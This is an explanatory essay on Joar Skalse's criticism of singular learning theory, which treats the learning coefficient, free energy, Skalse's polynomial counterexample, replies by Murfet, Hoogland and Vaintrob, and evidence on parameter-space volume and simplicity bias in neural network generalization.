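# Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory, and arguments from parameter-space volume

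## What does singular learning theory say about why neural networks generalize?

In November 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on the online forum LessWrong. Skalse claimed that singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, does not explain why neural networks generalize, or do well on data outside their training set.

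Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed singular learning theory (SLT) with his students and collaborators over some twenty years. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer who was at the University of Melbourne in 2024, had begun using it to study deep learning a few years earlier. Timaeus is a research group that applies the theory to AI safety. In AXRP's *38.2* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Jesse Hoogland said the group's outreach included talks and a workshop called SLT for Alignment. Skalse had worked on generalization in neural networks some years earlier, before turning to reward learning.

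### The puzzle

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly computes the loss (a number that is high when the predictions are bad) on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure uses only data from the training set.

The training set alone does little to determine which function a network learns. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained standard architectures on examples whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They did badly on test data because the random labels had no pattern that could carry over to new examples.

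Skalse gives a variant that sharpens the difficulty. In it, a network trains on all of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with true labels on the training images and random labels on the test images. The network can often fit all of these labels, so it can express a function that is perfect on the training set and useless on the test set. There are vastly more such functions than good ones, because almost every way of labelling the test images is mostly wrong. Researchers at the University of Maryland similarly point out in *Understanding generalization through visualization* that some parameter settings fit the training data perfectly but get most other predictions wrong. Ordinary training, however, seldom ends at one of these settings.

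Skalse compares neural networks with polynomials. If you fit a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 points, you should expect terrible predictions between the points, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 MNIST images generalizes fine, and usually does better with more parameters. This contrast is slightly overstated, since, as a commenter pointed out, many polynomial regressions also improve as one adds terms beyond the point of perfect fit. Something must make the network more likely to learn some of the functions that fit the data than others. This tendency is called inductive bias, and the puzzle is where it comes from. The puzzle concerns limited data, because classical theory already explains why any reasonably well-behaved learner generalizes when data is unlimited.

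### Parameters, functions and the posterior

Training adjusts a network's parameters, and the parameter-function map assigns to each parameter setting w the function the network computes. Generalization is a property of that function. In a neural network, many settings give the same function, and SLT describes what this implies for a Bayesian learner.

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings w instead of looking for a single best one. Before seeing any data, it assigns them a prior φ(w). After n samples, the posterior probability of w is proportional to φ(w)·e^(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those samples. Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, small differences in loss become large differences in probability as n grows. With 1,000 samples, a setting whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in relative probability.

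Watanabe measures accuracy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence K(w), which is how far the distribution predicted by a network with parameters w is from the distribution that generates the data. It equals the expected loss minus a constant that no learner can remove, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The theorems assume that the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and that the loss is analytic in the parameters, a strong form of smoothness.

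### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

Most textbook statistics deals with regular models, in which any small change to the parameters changes the predicted distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior of such a model approaches a bell curve around the best parameter setting. Neural networks are not regular. For example, many use ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network computing the same function. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, episode 31 of AXRP (2024), Murfet uses "degeneracy" to mean any way of varying the parameters that leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

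The doubling trick works everywhere in parameter space, and Murfet finds such degeneracies rather boring. Other degeneracies exist only in some places. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output, but this is no longer true if an outgoing weight is nonzero. Some solutions are therefore more degenerate than others, and a Bayesian learner weights them differently.

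The learning coefficient, λ, also known by its older name, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), measures how degenerate a parameter setting is. In Murfet's example, the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀². Any move away from the minimum raises the loss, and λ is half the number of squares, so 5. If the model still has ten parameters but only eight squares appear in the loss, the minimum is a flat two-dimensional sheet along which one can move without raising the loss, and λ is 4. Lower λ means more degeneracy, and one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

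Half the number of squares is what λ comes to in these easy cases. The general account goes through volume. Let V(t) be the prior probability of all the settings whose KL divergence from the truth is below t. For small t, as Murfet's comments under Skalse's post set out,

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(log 1/t)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. The ten squares give a quick check. The settings with x₁² + … + x₁₀² below t fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √t, and the volume of that ball is proportional to t^5. With eight squares the volume goes as t^4. Tighten t by a factor of 100, and the ten-square volume shrinks ten-billion-fold while the eight-square volume shrinks only a hundred-million-fold. The more degenerate solution keeps more of its volume as the standard of accuracy rises.

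The multiplicity m matters where flat valleys cross. For example, with two parameters x and y, K = x²y² is zero along both axes. In the square from −1 to 1, the area where K is below t is about 2·t^(1/2)·log(1/t), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. On either axis away from the crossing, λ is also 1/2, but m is 1. In a summary of SLT that he calls very rough, Skalse says that a crossing of two valleys removes two effective dimensions, while a single valley removes one. This overstates the effect in this simplest kind of crossing, where λ is unchanged and the volume gains only a logarithmic factor.

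Deriving λ exactly for even one model can take a doctoral student's work in difficult algebraic geometry, so for large networks researchers estimate it by sampling parameter settings near the trained one. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) presents such an estimator and applies it to image models, transformer language models and deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Deep linear networks are products of matrices, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already derived their true λ, so the estimates could be checked against it. Murfet reported on AXRP that the estimator did well on these networks. The true λ of language models is unknown, and for them he trusted changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size.

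### From volume to the posterior

A region's posterior weight is the integral of φ(w)·e^(−n·K(w)) over the region, up to a factor that is the same for every region. The exponential is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is far above it. So the integral comes to roughly V(1/n), the volume of settings that n samples cannot yet tell from the truth, which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Take minus the logarithm, put back the loss L at the region's best point, and the result is Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

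F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a constant-order term

The free energy is minus the log of the unnormalized posterior weight, so the region with the lowest value is the most probable one.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 everywhere, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. Liam Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, applies the BIC to points scattered around a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree 15 has a slightly lower loss than a quadratic (0.924 against 0.928), but the BIC penalizes its extra parameters, so it has a worse score (87.2 against 62.8, where lower is better). In this example, the statistician has to specify the candidate models separately. In a singular model, λ varies between regions of the same model, so the comparison is built into the posterior.

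As an example of this tradeoff, suppose region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has a lower loss of 0.09 but λ = 10. Ignoring lower-order terms, at 1,000 samples the free energy of A is 100 + 13.8 = 113.8 and that of B is 90 + 69.1 = 159.1, so A is more probable by a factor of e^45. The two regions are equally probable when 0.01·n = 8·log n, which happens at about 7,100 samples. At 10,000 samples, B is more probable by a factor of e^26. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from ten to one for A to ten to one for B over only about 500 samples. SLT researchers call such a jump a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

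Watanabe also proved that, for large n, the expected Bayesian generalization error exceeds its minimum by about λ/n. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by posterior probability, and this error is the KL divergence between that average and the truth. The result fits the free energy formula, because the expected loss on the next sample equals the increase in free energy when n rises by one, and λ log n grows at the rate λ/n. At 1,000 samples, the extra loss is about 0.005 for Murfet's ten-square solution and about 0.004 for the eight-square solution.

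Even within the theory, the most probable region is not always the one that generalizes best at a given sample size. At 1,000 samples, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.102 in region A and 0.09 + 0.010 = 0.100 in region B. B has been the better predictor since about sample 800, but the posterior favors A until sample 7,100. This is because the free energy is a running total of prediction losses, and B's early losses were high.

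This quantity also differs from what practitioners mean by generalization, which is the test error of one network from one run of SGD. Murfet said on AXRP that nobody had systematically closed the gap between the two.

### Why λ is not the width of a basin

In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet objected to reading this as showing that good solutions sit in wide basins and training ends up in wide basins more often. He wrote that if λ merely recorded how much of parameter space a solution takes up, the free energy formula would add little to the BIC. But the total prior volume of a region enters only the constant-order term of the formula.

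The exponent λ measures how much more information it takes to halve the error. Suppose one has a setting whose error is below t and wants one whose error is below t/2. Leaving the logarithm aside, the volume formula makes the acceptable set smaller by a factor of 2^λ, so picking out a member of it takes λ more bits. That is five bits per halving for the ten-square solution and four for the eight-square one. Making the whole region a thousand times larger changes c but not the number of bits per halving. Murfet calls this a "microscopic" statement, as opposed to a "macroscopic" one about large regions. The LessWrong post *my impression of singular learning theory* gives a similar account of what is non-trivial in SLT, which is that the volume clusters at the singular points as the band of permitted loss narrows around the minimum.

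Suppose region A has 22,000 times the prior volume of region B. This lowers A's free energy by 10 relative to B's, regardless of sample size. B still overtakes A, but at about 8,200 samples instead of 7,100.

The correction can be overstated, though. Log n grows slowly, reaching only about 14 at a million samples, so a large enough advantage in volume can outweigh a modest advantage in λ at any sample size that occurs in practice. Murfet conceded on AXRP that the constant-order term made a noticeable difference in his group's experiments on one small network. Skalse replied that he had always thought of λ as a local quantity, so the correction applies more to the popular picture of SLT than to his argument.

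### The popular version

Skalse was mostly criticizing what readers had taken away from two expositions. One of them, Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023), summarized the theory as a chain of equivalences: complex singularities ⟺ fewer parameters ⟺ simpler functions ⟺ better generalization. A singularity here is a point where the set of best parameter settings is not smooth, such as where two valleys cross.

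Most of the chain has a counterpart in the formulas. "Fewer parameters" is a loose name for a low λ, and the λ/n result connects a low λ to better generalization in the Bayesian sense, at equal accuracy. "Simpler functions" has no counterpart, because λ belongs to a parameter setting inside a particular model and the theorems contain no separate measure of how simple a function is. Skalse criticized this link with the example of a polynomial learner in which a more complicated function has the lower λ.

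Hoogland's post is more guarded than its title. Hoogland calls SLT a promising route to understanding generalization, but lists open problems that include the contrived character of the Bayesian generalization error and, as the biggest source of doubt, the unclear relation between Bayesian inference and SGD. Carroll is similarly guarded. After introducing the puzzle from Zhang and colleagues and deriving the λ/n result, Carroll writes that this is why neural networks can generalize well, then adds "...sort of", because nobody has shown that SGD ends up in the regions where the posterior concentrates. The word "can" also limits the claim, which is easy to miss.

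Some people take singular learning theory (SLT) to explain why neural networks generalize. A summary of Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) by the AI safety organization FAR.AI says so without qualification. The LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) said that a theory of why SGD on large networks generalizes was far from established, which surprised a commenter who thought that SLT "already did this part". The commenter reasoned that simpler hypotheses occupy more volume in parameter space, so SGD finds them first. Others replied that SLT is about Bayesian learning, not SGD, and that it shows neural network priors strongly favor some solutions without showing that those solutions are the good ones.

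## Why does Skalse say the theory fails to explain generalization, and what do its researchers reply?

Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that understanding how a learner generalizes requires understanding its inductive bias. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map. SLT abstracts away from both, so Skalse concludes that it cannot explain generalization from limited data.

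Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that SLT does not abstract from these things, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. He is right about the map. The prior matters much less. Lin (2010) proved in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that multiplying it by any smooth positive function leaves λ and m unchanged. But Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets their assumptions, good or bad. They give the consequences of a given map, which is enough to support Skalse's conclusion.

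For the same reason, Skalse calls the λ/n result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". It guarantees good predictions relative to the prior built into the learner, which is useful only if that prior resembles the problems we face. One commenter replied that this is exactly what the result is meant to show, and that it is far from trivial. Skalse agreed that it takes many lines to prove, but thought it explained little about real networks.

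### The polynomial example

To show that a learner can satisfy SLT's assumptions and still have a bad bias, Skalse gives a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data are a single point, (1,1). Both x⁴ and the constant function 1 pass through it, and the constant is intuitively the better guess. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around the constant. The learner would then prefer the more complicated function. Skalse adds that one can build the same kind of example with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

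The first version of the post swapped the parameters, which made the constant solution the more degenerate one until a commenter noticed the mistake. Murfet wrote that he was not sure which of two such functions had the lower λ, and nobody else in the discussion worked it out. The calculation is short but appears to be unpublished.

It needs two rules that follow from results in Lin. The square of a product of k different variables has λ = 1/2 and m = k at the point where all the variables are zero. If a loss is a sum of terms that share no variables, the λ's of the terms add, and so do their values of m−1.

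Since λ is defined relative to a true function, take each function in turn as the truth. Assume Gaussian noise and at least five different values of x, so that only the right coefficients fit. Up to constant factors, which affect neither λ nor m, the KL divergence is then the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. If the truth is x⁴, this sum is

(θ₁−1)² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅)²

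Each of the five terms contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2 at the most degenerate solution. The terms have m = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so for the whole solution m−1 = 0+1+2+3+4 = 10, and m = 11.

If the truth is the constant 1, the first term becomes θ₁² and the last becomes (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅−1)². Five numbers whose product is 1 are all nonzero, so no valleys cross where the last term is zero, and that term behaves like the square of one variable, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The total is again λ = 5/2, but m−1 is now 0+1+2+3+0 = 6, so m = 7.

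So the two functions have the same λ, and x⁴ has an advantage only in the log log n term of the free energy. To leading order, this advantage is a factor proportional to (log n)⁴, which grows sixteenfold as n goes from a thousand to a million.

Skalse's count of directions is wrong at points where sets of solutions cross. At the most degenerate setting for x⁴, any one of the other 14 parameters can vary alone without changing the function. But they cannot all vary together, because at least one of θ₂ and θ₃ must stay at zero. With that restriction, the set of solutions has ten dimensions for x⁴ and also for the constant.

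The claim also fails if we take the single data point literally. If every sample has x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ alone always changes that sum, so the solutions form a smooth surface with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere, and λ gives no reason to prefer one solution over another.

The learner may well favor x⁴ anyway. If the prior for each parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, θ₁ is larger than 1/2 in absolute value half the time, while the product of five parameters is that large less than once in a thousand draws. This preference comes from the prior and the parameter-function map, and it belongs to the constant-order term in the free energy formula. This weakens the example but supports the argument, because with so little data the choice depends on something SLT's leading terms leave out.

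A small change also produces the difference in λ that Skalse wanted. Give the learner five parameters, and let the coefficients of x⁴, x³, x², x and 1 be θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵. A loss of θ^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k), because it stays below t on an interval whose width is proportional to t^(1/(2k)). With varied inputs, the two functions now have:

- for x⁴, λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10 ≈ 1.14
- for the constant 1, λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/2 ≈ 1.54

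In the second line, the final 1/2 replaces 1/10 because θ₅ now has to be 1, where θ₅⁵ is not flat. At 1,000 samples, the gap of 0.4 means a factor of about 16 in posterior weight.

If the powers are reversed, so that the coefficient of x⁴ is a fifth power and the constant term is a plain parameter, the learner can still express exactly the same functions, but the constant has λ ≈ 1.14 and x⁴ has λ ≈ 1.54. So Skalse's general point still holds. The theorems do not tie a low λ to a simple function, and that link has to come from the parameter-function map.

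### Are neural networks different?

Hoogland suspected that the polynomial example was pathological because its symmetries are generic. One can double θ₂ and halve θ₃ anywhere in parameter space without changing the function, as with the weights of a ReLU unit. Hoogland thought that the more interesting symmetries of neural networks are local. Suppose a ReLU network learns a function of one variable, made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them becomes invisible and can slide along the line to the next breakpoint without changing the function. A function with fewer visible bends leaves breakpoints more room to move, so simpler functions have more local degeneracy.

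In a reply that also appears in *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, Skalse agreed that the example is "artificial and cherry-picked". He thought Hoogland was probably right about neural networks, but said one can choose a parameterization that makes the claim false.

The calculation supports Skalse here. Hoogland's diagnosis does not quite fit even the original example, because when c = 0, the curve θ₂θ₃ = c becomes two lines that cross at θ₂ = θ₃ = 0. Such crossings are local, and they account for the whole difference between m = 11 and m = 7. The version with powers has no continuous symmetries. It is degenerate only because the constant term hardly changes as θ₅ varies near zero.

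Hoogland's remaining claim is a conjecture about neural networks that most people in the discussion found plausible. Carroll also called the example pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse said he believed this too.

One commenter sketched why a function that needs fewer neurons tends to have a lower λ in a given network. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, and the learner has four. If two of the learner's neurons have the same input weights, output weight can move from one to the other without changing the function. Alternatively, one neuron can have an output weight of zero, so that its input weights do not matter. A learner with only three neurons does not have this freedom when it fits these data, so the spare neuron makes the solution more degenerate.

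Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches our prior about the world. The commenter replied that it instead assumes small networks are a better match for whatever generates real data. I think both are partly right. The sketch gives a reason why small networks would get a low λ, but the claim that the world resembles a small network needs separate support.

Hoogland then proposed that the explanation might lie at a higher level, in symmetries. In physics, systems that differ in microscopic detail often behave alike near a critical point if they share the same symmetries. If something similar held for neural networks, most details of the parameter-function map would not matter. Skalse replied that fully connected and convolutional networks differ noticeably in how they generalize, as do transformers and the older LSTM networks, and that these differences come from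 the map.

### Possible versus actual generalization

Murfet made the most useful contribution to the exchange by splitting the puzzle in two:

- (i) How can overparameterized models generalize well at all, given that classical criteria such as the BIC penalize every extra parameter?
- (ii) Why do neural networks, among all possible overparameterized models, in fact generalize well?

He thought SLT comes close to settling (i). The remaining work is to justify the large-n limit, connect Bayesian error with ordinary test error, and check some technical conditions. He thought the theory was far from answering (ii), because an answer must include something specific to neural networks. The results of that kind he could list were values of λ for networks with tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's then forthcoming work on deep linear networks. He added that nobody knows what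 separates neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and later edited the post to point readers to the comment. He did not find (i) very mysterious either, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner should give some prior probability to every computable model, and from that point of view the number of parameters matters little.

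Murfet still claimed some progress on (ii). He used a formula of Watanabe's for the Gibbs generalization error, which is the expected loss on new data of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior:

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the loss at the best point of the region, and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the losses on individual samples vary across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, ν equals λ. With ten parameters and 1,000 samples, the excess loss is then 0.010, twice the excess loss from averaging predictions over the posterior. A single draw resembles one trained network more closely than the average does, but the comparison still assumes that SGD behaves like a draw from the posterior.

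If one accepts that, (ii) becomes the question of why neural networks on natural data have low L₀, λ and ν. Skalse called this reduction relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would be more productive. The reduction replaces a vague question with quantities that researchers can try to estimate, but it does not show that those quantities are low. The formula also holds for the learner with powers, where it correctly implies that x⁴ is easier to learn than a constant.

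Skalse also criticized how SLT researchers had presented the theory, and Murfet called this criticism fair. He had met people, at a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, who believed that SLT had resolved (ii), and he accepted that the broad use of "generalization" in introductory posts invited this mistake. He said he would talk to the posts' authors about adding context. Carroll defended his title, arguing that almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time and that an introduction has to get attention before it explains the caveats.

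Murfet said he now saw SLT as valuable mainly for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training. Skalse had already written in the post that SLT might help with such questions, so they did not disagree on this.

### How much data is enough?

Skalse's other main objection is that SLT's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where generalization is unsurprising. He cites a classical theorem about learners that minimize their training error. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the learner can label in every possible way. Given on the order of (d/ε²)·(1 + log(1/δ)) examples, the learner comes within ε of its lowest achievable error with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the data distribution.

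With d = 500,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound d/ε² comes to 200 million examples, while Skalse's MNIST comparison used 50,000 images. A commenter pointed out that such bounds are far looser than what networks achieve in practice. Skalse replied that he had meant only the case where there is enough data to outweigh the learner's bias.

Skalse also argued against the more specific hope that the posterior concentrates where valleys of low loss cross, so that one could understand a network by examining a finite number of such points. His counterexample is the loss min(|x|,|y|), which is zero along both axes. The axes cross at the origin, but a random walk at low loss spends most of its time elsewhere.

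One can check this on the square where x and y each run from −1 to 1. For any small cutoff, about 10% of the area where min(|x|,|y|) is below the cutoff lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates. The same share of the axes' length lies there, so the area is not concentrated around the point where the axes cross.

SLT's theorems do not cover this loss, because its sharp creases make it non-analytic. An analytic loss that is zero along both axes must contain xy as a factor, which makes it flatter near the crossing. For the loss x²y², about 55% of the area where |xy| is below 10⁻⁴ lies in the same small square. So when the loss is analytic, the posterior does concentrate near the crossing, as SLT predicts.

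But the attraction grows very slowly. The cutoff |xy| < 10⁻⁴ means a loss below 10⁻⁸, which is about what a hundred million samples can resolve. For the share to reach 95%, |xy| would have to be below roughly 10⁻⁴⁰, which would take about 10⁷⁹ samples. Skalse blamed the combination of analyticity and infinite data, but in this example the effect comes mostly from the infinite data.

Murfet agreed that the limit is one of the main uncertainties about SLT as a theory of deep learning, and he regarded its validity as an empirical question. His group had been pleasantly surprised by how well the free energy formula worked at relatively low n, but he left open whether it would stay useful for large language models. He also thought the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD was probably a bigger problem than Skalse did. Skalse had said he would not press that point because his own explanation of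 generalization also treats SGD as close to Bayesian sampling.

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, stated the objection more precisely. SLT fixes the number of parameters and lets n, the number of training examples, grow, but real networks have enormous numbers of parameters. In the worst case, the n at which the theory's predictions become reliable grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

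The degeneracy also has to be exact. Adding 10⁻⁶·(x² + y²) to the loss x²y² changes the limiting λ at the origin from 1/2 to 1, although a learner with a few thousand samples could not detect the difference. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case arguments like these are weak on their own, since many approximations work far better than they are guaranteed to, so he offers two cases in which he thinks the theory actually fails.

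One is a small network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face). Mean field theory, a method from physics, predicts its Bayesian behavior well. To a first approximation, the network draws each neuron's input weights at random from a fixed distribution, and the free energy depends on the number of neurons, not on any singularity. Watanabe's λ is always a rational number, but the number that plays its role here is not.

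The other case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives an exact answer if some of the matrix's singular values (its stretching factors in different directions) are zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob notes that in trained networks they tend to fall off gradually, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5. With α = 0.4, the hundredth is still 16% of the first and the thousandth 6%, so no clear gap separates the large values from the small ones. According to Vaintrob, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong rate of change of the free energy with n. He only sketches the mathematics, so this case is weaker evidence than a published derivation would be.

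Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work by Timaeus and others, but argues that it does not depend on SLT proper. Estimates of λ can track interesting changes whether or not a singularity causes those changes. If so, Murfet's empirical test must check whether the estimates change with n as Watanabe's formula predicts, not just whether they are informative. Vaintrob believes that in the regimes of interest they do not change this way, even approximately.

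## Do simple functions fill more of a network's parameter space?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse explains generalization without using λ, by making two claims. The first is that if one draws a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. The second is that SGD finds each function about as often as one would by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. If both claims hold, training will usually produce a simple function that fits the data. Such a function predicts well only if real problems tend to have simple solutions, which Skalse treats as an assumption about the world that mathematics cannot prove.

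### The bias toward simple functions

Algorithmic information theory, the study of how far one can compress individual objects, supplies the first step. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, applied a bound from that field to neural networks. If P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters give the function f, then

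P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that produces f. The constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the probability. The bound holds only if the map has a short description and many parameter settings give the same function.

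To see where such a bound comes from, suppose f turns up once in every 1,024 draws. At most 1,024 functions can be that common, so we can describe f by giving the map and then using ten bits to give f's place in a list of functions ordered by probability. A function that needs a longer description than this must turn up less often.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3×10³⁸, and it can express almost all of them. They drew random parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r·ln 2^128), or roughly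 1% for the most common one. If this pattern continues to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can directly show only about ten. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that their tables of outputs can be shortened a lot by exploiting repeated patterns.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that a bias exists in one simple case, the perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If it has n binary inputs, no constant term and random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. For example, with two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four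 choices of sign give counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. Seven different functions output 1 exactly once, and their combined probability is also 1/128. Functions with balanced outputs are far more numerous, so each has a much lower probability on average. This bias toward lopsided functions only partly matches a bias toward simple ones, because a function whose outputs alternate between 0 and 1 is simple but perfectly balanced.

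### What the upper bound leaves open

The bound prevents any complex function from being common, but it does not guarantee that simple functions are common. A commenter on Skalse's post agreed that SLT does not explain neural networks' simplicity bias, but thought that Skalse had not explained it either. The bound holds for any parameter-function map with a short description, including the map for polynomial fitting, which is Skalse's own example of a model that generalizes badly.

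The bound does not guarantee generalization, since even a lookup table satisfies it. The table has one parameter for each of the 128 inputs and outputs 1 wherever the parameter is positive. If positive and negative values are equally likely, every function has a probability of exactly 2^(−128). Writing out a function's table takes 128 bits, so no function has a complexity much above that, and the bound holds. But fitting the training inputs has no effect on the parameters for the other inputs, so the table does not generalize at all.

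The commenter wrote that we need to explain why neural networks give a low probability to so few of the simple functions that matter in practice. Networks do give some of these functions a low probability. For example, a feedforward network cannot easily express a simple function that uses a loop.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had acknowledged that their argument does not prove that maps are biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. Mingard and colleagues added that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

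Evidence about neural networks therefore has to come from measuring P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, also varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used networks of tanh units, in which larger random weights weaken that bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 made significantly more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picked uniformly among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

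Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so the number of functions grows as the probability of each one falls. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), attributes the success of neural networks to structured data and a bias that exactly counteracts this growth.

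This partly answers the commenter. Both kinds of network are biased toward simple functions, but only one generalizes well, so generalization depends on the strength of the bias, which can be measured. Changing the initial weights changes both P(f) and how SGD proceeds. The change in P(f) probably caused most of the difference in errors, because a Bayesian calculation based on the measured probabilities predicted the main trends in both sets of trained networks. Why ordinary networks have a bias of about the right strength is still unexplained.

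### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

Skalse also coauthored the main evidence for the second step, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). He and his coauthors trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped training as soon as the network labelled every training image correctly, and repeated this a million times from new random parameters. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ different functions.

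For comparison, they needed the probability that a randomly sampled network computes each function, given that the network fits the 10,000 images. Finding networks that fit that many images by random sampling would take far too long, so they estimated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches randomly sampled networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

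For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Agreement was similar for convolutional networks, for an LSTM network that classified film reviews and for several variants of SGD, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

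The agreement is less surprising than it seems given the 10³⁰ possible labelings. With an error below 2%, both methods label almost all of the 100 images correctly. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods that agree on which few images are hard, and how hard they are, will therefore also agree on the probability of each complete set of labels. This is still evidence of a shared bias, but the match is on about a hundred numbers, one error probability for each image.

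### Sampling networks without gradient descent

Later work tests both steps together as the "volume hypothesis", which is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that do not. The most direct test is "guess and check", or drawing parameters at random until a setting fits. The expected number of draws rises steeply with the number of training examples, so this works only for tiny datasets.

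An early study by Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalized about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how the study initialized SGD. Using 16 training images of zeros and sevens and the original initialization, they measured a test accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. The initial weights were so large that the loss became tiny once the network labeled the training images correctly, and SGD nearly stopped. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. Making the network wider also helped SGD but not guess and check.

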